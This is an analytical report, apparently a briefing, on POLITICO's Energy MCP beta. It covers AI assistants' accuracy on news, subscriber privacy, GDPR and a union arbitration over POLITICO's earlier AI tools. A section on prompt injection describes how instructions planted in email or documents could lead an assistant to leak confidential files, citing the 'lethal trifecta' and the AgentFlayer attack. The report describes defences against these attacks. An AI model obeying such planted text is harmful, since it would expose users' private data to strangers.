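The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters. Its 2025 study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 news questions and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers didn't choose them to trip the assistants up.

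Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. The assistants therefore had access to trusted articles, but they could still use anything else on the web.

Journalists at each broadcaster then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions and attributed them to the broadcaster. A problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or seriously affect that aspect of the answer.

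They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers. These included links that didn't support the claim, answers with no sources and false statements about where information came from. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context.

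| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the average considerably, almost entirely because of its sourcing. The four assistants were close on accuracy, between 18% and 22%. The study didn't include Claude, so it covers only two of the three assistants in POLITICO's test.

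Some errors came from outdated information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. It also said, in an answer about bird flu, that a vaccine trial was under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Other answers distorted accurate sources. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

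The assistants also mishandled quotations, with significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained one. For example, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. A POLITICO subscriber who pastes an altered quotation into a briefing could misquote a senator.

The assistants did best on simple, stable facts. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 46% of answers about how the tariffs were calculated. The EBU and BBC concluded that assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines, detailed information and claims that need careful attribution. Most energy policy questions fit at least one of those descriptions.

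In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

All these percentages come from old software. The free ChatGPT in the study ran GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced with a basic version of GPT-5 when the results came out. Its newest models are now GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Gemini ran 2.5 Flash, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Microsoft and Perplexity didn't specify which models their free products used. Claude Sonnet 4, from the Digital Corps pilot, is just as dated. Anthropic's top models are now Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

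The pilot found nearly perfect answers, while the broadcasters found serious problems in almost half. The difference in setup explains much of this gap. The pilot's server returned the exact figure requested, but the broadcasters' assistants had to search the whole web and summarize prose. The Energy MCP falls between these, with a dedicated server that supplies ordinary news articles. It should reduce sourcing errors because the server can include the correct link with each article. It is less likely to prevent a model from changing an article's meaning.

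### What 2026 research adds

EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published a second international round. When the EBU called for new AI rules at a United Nations event in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures from October 2025.

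The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a smaller test in 2026, asking several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of those questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave an old policy or figure as the current one, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. An assistant could easily make the same mistake by applying Texas's rules to the whole United States, or Germany's to the whole European Union.

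In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject. A correct article on the web therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant will find and use it.

The public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, got more encouraging results the same month. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We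 tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). A model that checks what a question assumes would help a subscriber who has misremembered a ruling, though rejecting a false premise is a different skill from summarizing a true article.

Models have also become very good at finding a passage in a long text. In one OpenAI test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a very long document. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and 96.3% on texts up to twice that length. Five news articles would come to perhaps 10,000 tokens, so if an answer from the Energy MCP leaves out an important paragraph that the server returned, the length of the material probably isn't the reason.

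Researchers often test tool selection separately. NVIDIA's When2Call checks whether a model recognises when it should use a tool and when no available tool fits. Artificial Analysis now includes it in a composite index, alongside tests of knowledge and document reading. None of these tests covers the whole process of answering a news question, from the tool call to the final citation. A model could do well on all of them and still fail on POLITICO's material, because its answers would also depend on POLITICO's tool description and search engine.

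In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism compared eight AI search engines and found that all of them cited news badly, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study has separate categories for invented links, unverifiable claims about sources, and credit given to the wrong outlet when several carry the same story.

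Readers rarely catch such mistakes. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Lawyers and lobbyists may be more careful, since their reputations depend on the answer. But only subscribers can open links to POLITICO Pro articles, so a client who receives the finished memo may have no way to check it.

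An assistant's errors could hurt POLITICO's reputation, because subscribers could blame POLITICO for the model's mistakes. In a BBC survey that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### Why energy policy is especially difficult

Energy rules change often, but accurate articles about the old ones stay in the archive. The US Environmental Protection Agency finished one set of carbon limits for power plants in 2015, replaced it in 2019, finished another in 2024 and then moved to repeal that one. If the search ranks a detailed explainer from 2024 above a short item about the repeal, the model can summarize the explainer accurately and still mislead the reader.

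Case names and numbers cause a different problem. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gives each case a docket number and adds a suffix for later stages. In an invented example, ER26-1000-000 is a grid operator's original application and ER26-1000-001 is a later amendment. Software that searches by meaning may treat the two as nearly identical because most of the words around them are the same. Exact keyword matching works better here, so a good search engine for this subject probably needs both methods.

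Political reporting also relies on anonymous sources. A POLITICO story might attribute a plan to "two people familiar with the discussions", which signals that the plan is unofficial and could change. An assistant asked for a short summary may drop the attribution and state the plan as fact. The broadcasters' study found similar problems with attribution even when sources were named. For instance, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, although the article it cited attributed the remark correctly.

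Many energy stories are about decisions that haven't been made yet. Reporters write that a commission is likely to vote on Thursday, that a draft is circulating or that a company plans to appeal. These stories go out of date within days, and POLITICO doesn't normally rewrite them. An assistant that finds only the preview may tell a subscriber that the vote is still to come, or assume that it went as predicted. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini and ChatGPT were both still describing Donald Trump's return to office as a possibility in May 2025, four months after it happened.

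POLITICO could reduce some of these errors by having its server return the publication date with every passage, label rules as proposed, final or repealed, and put newer stories about the same docket first. Somebody would have to update the labels whenever a court or an agency acts. Subscribers can also check an important claim against the official record. If they have also connected GovInfo's MCP server, the model could compare POLITICO's account of a final rule with the published text.

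A clear message when a search finds nothing would help too. ChatEurope, a European media project, said in December 2026 that its chatbot bases its answers exclusively on vetted news articles. POLITICO can't impose that restriction inside Claude or ChatGPT, where the model can always fall back on its training. POLITICO's server could still return a message that no articles matched, with an instruction for the model to tell the user. Mendoza and colleagues suggest similar messages for government servers but describe them as ideas that still need research.

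### How the beta could measure accuracy

A useful test would put the same questions to each assistant several times, with the POLITICO connector on and off. Reviewers would record whether the assistant used the connector, whether the search returned the right article, whether the answer matched that article and whether each link supported its claim. POLITICO's server can supply the search records, but testers or the AI companies would have to supply the answers.

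A small beta could detect a large improvement but not a slight difference between assistants. If 77 out of 100 answers were sound, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so POLITICO could conclude very little about which assistant was better if Claude scored 77 and Copilot scored 81. The test should also include questions that the archive can't answer, because the server in the Digital Corps pilot did harm on questions of that kind.

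POLITICO would have to repeat the test whenever the models changed. Mendoza and colleagues recommend keeping a standard set of questions for this. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, so accuracy figures from the first weeks of the beta could apply to a model that subscribers no longer use by the end of the beta.

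## Who sees a subscriber's questions, and what are the security risks?

The AI company receives everything a subscriber types into the assistant, along with the text that POLITICO's server sends back. POLITICO receives the search query and can tell which account it came from. The subscriber's employer may be able to read both, depending on the assistant and its settings. An ordinary search can therefore reveal a secret even without an attacker. Attackers are a serious concern mainly when the assistant can also read the subscriber's email and files.

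### What one search can reveal

Suppose a utility called Northfield is about to buy a smaller company, Lakeshore Power, and neither has announced the deal. (Both companies are invented.) A Northfield lobbyist asks, "We're buying Lakeshore in March. Which state commissioners have opposed utility mergers, and why?"

The model might search POLITICO for "state commissioners opposed utility merger", which reveals little. It might also search for "Northfield Lakeshore acquisition commissioners", since company names often improve a search. POLITICO would then have a record of the deal under a Northfield employee's account. Even if no query mentioned an acquisition, anyone reading the log would learn a lot from a week of Northfield's searches about Lakeshore's debts, rate case and regulators.

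A connected app may also receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has memory turned on, relevant memories that ChatGPT has saved from earlier chats, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. If the lobbyist mentioned the merger in another chat last week, it could turn up in today's query. The app may also receive the user's IP address, device details and approximate location, sometimes with a postal code. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says that an app can't browse a user's memories and gets only what ChatGPT puts in each request.

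Copilot can draw on even more data. Microsoft tells developers that the queries Copilot shares with an agent, a type of add-on, can be based on the user's prompts, conversation history and Microsoft 365 data, which for many office workers includes their email and calendar.

What the employer sees depends on the plan. In ChatGPT Business, OpenAI doesn't automatically let administrators read members' private conversations. In the larger Enterprise plan, authorized administrators may be able to export conversations and records of app use, including the request sent to an app and the response. A bank or a utility may need such records for its regulators, but the records could also reveal a confidential merger to IT staff.

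If the model also searches the web, the secret can leak through its search queries too. Copilot sends its web queries to Bing, which Microsoft runs separately from Microsoft 365 and under different terms. Switching off the POLITICO connector wouldn't stop those searches.

### What the AI companies keep and train on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all promise business customers more than they promise people with personal accounts.

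| Assistant | Training on business accounts | Training on personal accounts | How long business chats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Not by default | If the user's settings allow it, but without raw connector content | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Not by default | If the user's settings allow it, and possibly with content from apps | Until the user deletes them |
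| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Not for foundation models | Separate terms for the consumer version of Copilot | As the employer's retention rules specify |

Large customers can shorten these retention periods to a minimum of 30 days in Claude Enterprise, according to Anthropic, and 90 days in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company may keep a chat for up to two years if its safety software flags the chat as a violation of its usage policy.

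Feedback is the exception most likely to affect a beta tester. When a Claude user clicks the thumbs-down button on an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, even in a business account. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw material from connectors, so POLITICO's articles would stay out unless someone had pasted them into the chat. The lobbyist's remark about buying Lakeshore would be included. An employer can disable the button, and testers can send complaints to POLITICO instead.

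If a subscriber connects the Energy MCP to a personal ChatGPT account with the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI may train on information it gets from the app, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. POLITICO's paid articles could then end up in training data without the licence that publishers usually sell for this purpose. OpenAI excludes some connected sources from training, and POLITICO could ask for the same exclusion or limit the service to business accounts. Anthropic's terms for connectors give it no right to train on data from a partner's server, and the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw connector content, as the business version does.

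A company that promises not to train on a conversation may still keep a copy of it. Anthropic logs the details of each tool call and the response. Courts can also require companies to keep conversations they would otherwise delete, as a US judge ordered OpenAI to do with ChatGPT conversations in 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. That order didn't cover Enterprise accounts.

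POLITICO's records are separate from all of these. If the lobbyist deletes the chat in Claude, Anthropic removes its copy, but the query stays in POLITICO's log for as long as POLITICO chooses.

### What POLITICO could do with the queries

The opening of the announcement in Editor & Publisher gives no terms for testers' data. Testers would have to check POLITICO's privacy policy and any beta agreement to learn how long the company keeps queries, whether it stores them with names, and which staff can read them. Modo Energy, by comparison, tells customers of its MCP server not to submit personal data, and takes responsibility for the account and usage data it collects when they connect.

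POLITICO has good reasons to study the queries. Engineers need them to find out why a search failed. Editors could learn that 40 people searched for a Texas transmission case that no reporter had covered. Before a renewal, the sales team could see which clients use the service heavily. It could also notice that a customer with only the federal package keeps searching for state news.

The same records could also lead to a scoop. A reporter who saw Northfield's searches on the service it pays for could start calling people about a merger with Lakeshore. Something similar happened at Bloomberg, which sells financial data terminals and also runs a newsroom. In 2013 Goldman Sachs complained that a Bloomberg reporter had asked about an employee's status after noticing that the person hadn't logged in to a terminal lately. Bloomberg reporters could see when customers had last logged in and which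 broad types of function they used. Bloomberg apologized and ended its reporters' access to this data.

Queries to a publisher's server can be personal as well as commercial. For example, the German magazine Der Spiegel has made the Nazi party's membership files searchable in ChatGPT and Claude through MCP (Langer, 2026, *How Der Spiegel brings the Nazi party membership files into ChatGPT*), and someone who enters a name may well be looking for a grandparent.

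POLITICO could protect subscribers by giving each department only the data it needs. A few engineers would see the text of queries, with account names removed, and delete it after perhaps 30 days. The sales team would see how often each client used the service but not what anyone asked. Editors would get a list of popular subjects and failed searches, limited to those that at least, say, ten different clients had searched for. Reporters would have no access to the log.

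That last threshold is hard to apply in a small beta. If only three testers work for utilities, a report that "utility merger" was a popular search narrows the likely searchers to those three. Until the service has more users, it is safest to ask testers directly what they were looking for and give the newsroom no access to the log.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to POLITICO's testers there, and the United Kingdom has a very similar law. The GDPR protects people's personal data, which includes a record that a named lobbyist searched for Lakeshore on Tuesday. It does not protect companies, so the merger's secrecy depends on contracts and, if either company is listed on a stock exchange, on the rules on inside information.

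POLITICO needs a legal basis for collecting the records, such as a contract with the tester or a legitimate interest that the tester's rights don't outweigh. It has to tell testers what data it collects and why, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. It can't collect more than it needs or later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If POLITICO stored searches to fix its search engine, it can't automatically use them for marketing. Testers can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion. They also have an absolute right to object to direct marketing, so a tester could stop POLITICO from using past searches to pitch an upgrade.

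EU countries exempt journalism from parts of the regulation. A publisher would probably struggle to use that exemption for its customers' search histories, which it collects to run a paid service.

The law gives the most duties to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's instructions. Microsoft acts as a processor for prompts and responses in business versions of Copilot, which normally makes the employer the controller. Modo Energy describes the AI provider as an independent controller of what Modo's customers type. A company's role can vary with the type of account and how the data is used, so POLITICO can't simply copy another publisher's notice. POLITICO is a controller of the queries it receives if it decides for itself what to do with them.

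Queries from Brussels may also reach servers in the United States. The GDPR allows that only with a recognised safeguard, such as standard contract clauses or an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately. An employer may have paid for ChatGPT to store its data in Europe, but that arrangement doesn't cover anything sent to an outside MCP server, which OpenAI treats as external sharing. The employer would have to ask POLITICO where its server and logs are.

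### Prompt injection

A language model receives both the user's request and the retrieved material as text, and cannot always distinguish instructions from other content. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a document, web page or email, hoping that a model will follow them. The user may never see the planted text.

A server that only returns POLITICO's articles is a fairly poor target for attackers, because POLITICO's staff write and edit the articles and an outsider can't easily add hidden text to them. If an attacker did get into the publishing system or the server, the most likely harm would be a distorted answer, such as one that left out a company's name. That would still be serious, because the altered text could reach every subscriber who searched for that subject.

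But anyone can email the lobbyist. If the assistant can read the inbox, open the merger files and send messages, an instruction planted in one email could lead it to send the files to a stranger. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. In 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity showed that a doctored document could make ChatGPT leak information from a connected Google Drive account, an attack of this kind that they named AgentFlayer.

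| What the assistant can use | Where planted text could come from | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|
| POLITICO's articles only | A break-in at POLITICO, or a passage quoted from an outside document | A misleading answer |
| Articles and the open web | Almost any website | A misleading answer, or a leak of details from the conversation |
| Articles, the web, email and files | Websites, incoming email and shared documents | A leak of confidential files, or messages sent in the user's name |

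Adding the POLITICO connector to an assistant that already has access to email and files doesn't increase the risk much. But the articles are most useful to a lobbyist when combined with the company's own documents, so subscribers have a reason to build the set-up in the last row.

### Protections and their limits

With OAuth sign-in, the assistant can reach only what the subscriber's POLITICO account allows, and the model never receives the access token. OpenAI says this leaves less for an attacker to steal through prompt injection. But according to Anthropic, if a connector doesn't specify which permissions it needs, Claude requests those the sign-in system publishes, which may be broader than necessary. POLITICO can avoid this by requesting only permission to search.

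MCP also lets a server label a tool as read-only. Under the specification, assistants should not rely on this label unless they trust the server, because a dishonest operator could apply it to any tool.

OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions from OpenAI and app developers over anything they find in a document. It also blocks links to untrusted destinations and monitors apps for unusual activity. OpenAI reports that the training has measurably increased resistance to prompt injection, but some attacks may still succeed. The company doesn't vet the custom MCP apps that customers add themselves, and it recommends that customers connect only to servers they know and trust. Anthropic gives similar advice.

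Approval settings are a more direct protection, but they don't suit the merger example well. ChatGPT users can choose "Always ask", "Allow read actions" or "Allow low-risk actions", and OpenAI offers "Allow all actions" for some apps. These settings mostly separate reading from changing things, and a POLITICO search counts as reading even though it sends a query to another company. With read actions allowed, the assistant could send "Northfield Lakeshore acquisition" without asking. With "Always ask", the lobbyist can check the request first, although people who approve 30 searches a day tend to stop reading them.

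Employers can add their own limits. ChatGPT Enterprise has a feature that restricts what a model can put into a tool's inputs, and OpenAI gives the example of an email tool that can write only to approved addresses. A company might use the feature to block searches that name a takeover target, though the model could still describe the target in other words.

Users can also keep access to files after their permissions change. Some connectors search a company's files live, while others keep a synced copy. Microsoft warns that a copy held by another company's AI tool may not reflect a permission change immediately. OpenAI updates its synced copies every hour. If Northfield removed the lobbyist from the merger team, the lobbyist might still be able to find the deal documents through ChatGPT for a short time.

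Disconnecting POLITICO stops future searches, but ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete old chats or memories that contain its reporting. For a sensitive subject, the lobbyist could start a temporary chat, turn off every connector except POLITICO's, and ask about utility mergers in general without naming either company.

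## How does the test differ from POLITICO's earlier AI products and licences?

In the Energy MCP test, POLITICO supplies the reporting and another company's assistant writes the answer. With its earlier AI products, POLITICO published machine-written text on its own website under its own name. POLITICO's owner, the German media company Axel Springer, signed a licence with OpenAI in 2023 that let ChatGPT summarize its articles for the general public.

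The difference between supplying articles and publishing answers could matter in a labour dispute. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that POLITICO had violated its contract with its journalists' union by launching two AI products without notice, bargaining or human oversight. POLITICO has since agreed to give up both. The union could bring a similar complaint about the Energy MCP, but some of the contract's wording applies less clearly to the new service.

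### The Policy Intelligence Assistant

The Policy Intelligence Assistant was a pair of report-writing tools on the POLITICO Pro website, where subscribers already read articles and tracked bills. POLITICO developed the more ambitious tool, the Report-Builder, with the company Capitol AI and released it in March 2025.

A subscriber typed a question, and within minutes the Report-Builder wrote a white paper with tables and graphs. It used only POLITICO's archive of more than a million news articles, analysis documents and legislative texts, according to the 2025 POLITICO Pro product page *POLITICO’s Policy Intelligence Assistant*. It linked each paragraph to its sources and marked the AI-generated text. The subscriber could rearrange the report, ask for more detail, and share the result as a PDF or a link.

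POLITICO Pro suggested prompts about upcoming deadlines, the positions of interested groups, and the messages most likely to appeal to a particular policymaker. For energy customers, it suggested a report on how competitors were responding to a policy. A subscriber could ask Claude or ChatGPT any of these questions with the Energy MCP turned on, so the new service meets much of the same demand.

POLITICO Pro advertised the reports as "stakeholder-ready at generation". A lobbyist could therefore send one to a client before anyone at POLITICO had read it.

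The other tool, the Impact Activity Report, was more modest. It summarized the bills a subscriber was tracking, with the subscriber's own notes, priorities and key dates. It wasn't part of the union's case.

### Moving from POLITICO's site to another company's assistant

POLITICO could repair the Report-Builder, and its product team did fix some of the errors journalists pointed out. With the Energy MCP, POLITICO can correct its own articles and server, but not the assistant that writes the answer.

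Subscribers get more flexibility in return. The Report-Builder worked from POLITICO's archive alone, whereas an assistant can also use other sources.

The Report-Builder's documents also carried POLITICO's branding, so a client could reasonably think that POLITICO stood behind them. But an answer in Claude looks like Claude's work, even if every link in it leads to POLITICO.

### Axel Springer's licence with OpenAI

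The 2023 licence covered articles from several Axel Springer titles, including POLITICO, Business Insider and the German newspapers Bild and Welt. ChatGPT could answer questions with summaries of selected articles, including paywalled ones, and had to credit and link to the originals, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI could also use the content to help train its models.

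OpenAI and Axel Springer didn't disclose the price or length of their licence. *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions* (Cullen and Davalos, Bloomberg) cited an unnamed source who put the deal at three years and tens of millions of euros. The licence was unrelated to the Report-Builder. An Axel Springer spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the licence did not provide for AI-generated content on the company's own news sites.

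Three years from the announcement is December 2026, so Axel Springer's licence with OpenAI may be running out during the first weeks of the beta. Neither company appears to have announced that it has been renewed, changed or ended. The licence may have started later than its announcement, or the companies may have extended it without publicity. OpenAI is still renewing some similar agreements, including one with the specialist publisher Future on 3 December (Future, 2026).

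It's also unclear whether the licence included POLITICO Pro. Axios reported that the deal covered paywalled content but listed only the main titles. If Pro articles were included, ChatGPT could already summarize some of them for non-subscribers, and the Energy MCP would add less in ChatGPT than in Claude. OpenAI may also have had permission to train on POLITICO's paid reporting long before the beta began.

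The end of the licence wouldn't necessarily affect the Energy MCP, because a tester's access depends on a POLITICO subscription.

Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI wasn't exclusive. In April 2024, Axel Springer and Microsoft announced a broader partnership in advertising, AI, content and cloud computing, with plans for chat products that would use Axel Springer's journalism. That announcement doesn't establish that Copilot can search POLITICO Pro's articles without the new connector.

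| | Report-Builder | OpenAI licence | Energy MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the AI model | POLITICO and Capitol AI | OpenAI | The subscriber or employer, by choosing an assistant |
| Where the answer appears | POLITICO Pro's website | ChatGPT | Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot |
| Who gets the answers | Pro subscribers | ChatGPT users | A small group of Pro Energy subscribers |
| What POLITICO can correct | The archive and, with Capitol AI, the tool | Its own articles | Its own articles and what its server returns |

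### What the union contract requires

The PEN Guild represents journalists at POLITICO and the former E&E News, and belongs to the Washington-Baltimore local of the NewsGuild, an American media union. The PEN Guild reported more than 270 members in December 2025 and more than 225 in May 2026, after POLITICO's layoffs and buyouts.

The Guild spent 20 months negotiating its first contract, a three-year agreement with some of the industry's first terms on AI, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. Members ratified it in 2024. Two of its AI provisions were central to the dispute.

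Under the notice provision, POLITICO must tell the union 60 days before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It must also bargain in good faith over the tool.

The oversight provision requires human oversight and compliance with POLITICO's standards of journalistic ethics when "Politico or its employees" use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering". MediaPost's *AI Fail* gives a fuller version, in which newsgathering includes collecting, organizing, recording and maintaining information. MediaPost calls the text POLITICO's AI policy, but *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) quotes the same words about ethics and oversight as contract language.

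The full contract doesn't appear to be public. Other parts of it may define "AI tool" or "newsgathering" more narrowly, which would affect any argument about the Energy MCP.

Such clauses are becoming more common. By July 2026, the NewsGuild had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). The POLITICO case was one of the first in the United States to test such provisions in arbitration, a private process in which a neutral outsider decides a dispute instead of a court.

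### The errors that led to arbitration

The dispute began with Live Summaries, a feature that put machine-written coverage of political events on POLITICO's homepage. POLITICO used it for the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. One summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which POLITICO's stylebook bars, and the feature also attributed political actions to the wrong people. POLITICO removed these errors without following its usual correction process, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025).

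The union filed its first grievances that August, months before the Report-Builder went live. The new tool then gave it a second case.

In June 2025, journalists taped printouts of the Report-Builder's mistakes to a wall in POLITICO's newsroom in Rosslyn, Virginia. One journalist had asked the tool what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool replied that the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal in the House and that the plumbers supported the No Tax on Tips Act. It attached a citation to the paragraph about the weavers.

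Another report described Republican lawmakers in Indiana preparing for the "potential overturning of Roe v. Wade". The Supreme Court had overturned that abortion ruling in 2022, and POLITICO had broken the news of the draft decision. Tani reports that POLITICO's product team later corrected this error and some others.

Both mistakes came from a tool that was supposed to use only POLITICO's archive. In the first, the model answered as if a false assumption in the question were true and linked real legislation to imaginary lobbyists. In the second, it treated an old story about a possible event as current.

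### How POLITICO defended the tools

POLITICO said the Report-Builder met customer demand, telling Semafor that a customizable summary of its content was "the most requested feature by our subscribers". The company described the tool as a work in progress, and its leaders argued that it worked more like a search engine for existing articles than a replacement for journalists.

At the arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025, the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified that the Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff didn't review its reports. He argued that the newsroom's editorial standards therefore didn't apply. Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab reported this testimony, and *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quotes it. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports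 as articles, Schatz said no, because the information did "not reflect reality". MediaPost quotes another part of his answer: "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article".

The Report-Builder wrote new sentences and cited reporters' bylined articles as support, whereas a search engine shows what reporters have already written. Journalists whose stories were cited for invented claims had good reason to object. The search-engine argument still has some force, because nobody expects an editor to check search results and subscribers could see that the tool was in beta.

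The union argued that POLITICO had skipped the notice, bargaining and human review it had agreed to only a year earlier. It didn't ask for a ban on AI. Its chair, Ariel Wittenberg, said on the day of the hearing, "We're not anti-AI, but AI must serve journalism, not undermine it".

### The ruling and the shutdown

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. POLITICO had violated both the notice and oversight provisions, according to CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union.

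He found that POLITICO had posted the Live Summaries prominently on the homepage without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. They contained factual errors, lacked context and broke stylebook rules. MediaPost, in an earlier account of the hearing that was more favourable to POLITICO, reported that editors controlled the tool behind the summaries but could barely keep up with its speed.

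The Report-Builder's 500-word reports contained "glaring errors" and misinterpretations that fell short of newsroom standards, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes the arbitrator as calling some of the material "erroneous and even absurd". He accepted that AI was faster than people but wrote that, in these uses, it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

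Neither POLITICO nor the union appears to have published the arbitrator's decision. Most of what is known about it comes from press releases by the union, which won the case and naturally selected the passages that favour its side. The releases don't explain in detail why the arbitrator rejected POLITICO's argument that the Report-Builder was outside the newsroom.

The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. POLITICO Pro was still marketing the Report-Builder in February 2026, when its *Download a Energy Policy Report* offered prospective customers a sample report on fossil fuel subsidies. In May, POLITICO agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The announcement doesn't mention any limit on other AI products.

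Axel Springer has shown no sign of losing interest in AI products and licences. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, once told staff, "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI."

### Could the contract cover the Energy MCP?

The settlement concerns two named products, so a complaint about the Energy MCP would have to rely on the contract. POLITICO's best argument is that the oversight provision covers AI that "Politico or its employees" use, while in the beta the subscriber uses an assistant that another company runs. POLITICO itself may contribute only articles that its editors have already reviewed. The comparison with a search engine was weak for a tool that wrote white papers, but it suits a server that finds and returns articles.

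The union could reply that subscribers still get a machine-written account of its members' journalism that no editor has checked. POLITICO built the connection, promotes it and chose which assistants to support. The Report-Builder also generated text only when a subscriber asked it to, and the arbitrator still found a violation. POLITICO would therefore need to show that it matters who runs the model and whose name is on the answer.

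The outcome of the argument could depend on how the server is designed. If it returns reporters' passages unchanged, POLITICO can say that people have edited every word it supplies. If it uses its own AI model to summarize several articles first, POLITICO is again producing unedited machine-written text, which the subscriber's assistant only passes on or rewrites. An AI search engine that only ranks articles falls in between. The union might call that "organizing" information, while POLITICO could answer that the provision is about how journalists gather news, not how customers find it.

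The notice provision depends on the effect on jobs. POLITICO could argue that reporters do the same work whether a subscriber reads an article on the website or asks Claude about it. That argument would be weaker if editors had to label every rule as proposed or final for the server, or investigate complaints about an assistant's answers. The union could argue that a service that writes a morning briefing on request might eventually replace some newsletter writers. After a year of layoffs and buyouts, its members would have reason to worry, but there is no evidence that POLITICO plans to cut jobs because of the Energy MCP.

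The arbitrator found that the Report-Builder required notice even though product staff had built it and no journalist had to operate it. If he reasoned that the tool did work normally done by journalists, that might also apply to the Energy MCP. If he relied mainly on its use of POLITICO's brand and reporters' bylines, the union's case would be weaker. Calling the service a beta probably wouldn't help POLITICO much, since the Report-Builder was also a beta.

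If the notice provision applies, POLITICO had to inform the union by about 18 September, 60 days before Editor & Publisher carried the announcement. Neither POLITICO nor the PEN Guild appears to have said publicly whether POLITICO gave that notice, or whether they think the contract covers the service.

Human oversight would be difficult because POLITICO's server doesn't receive the finished answers, so an editor can't approve them before a subscriber reads them. The two sides could instead agree, for example, to have journalists test a fixed set of questions every week, see the errors that subscribers report, and suspend the connector if the results are bad. The natural time to settle this would have been in bargaining before the launch.

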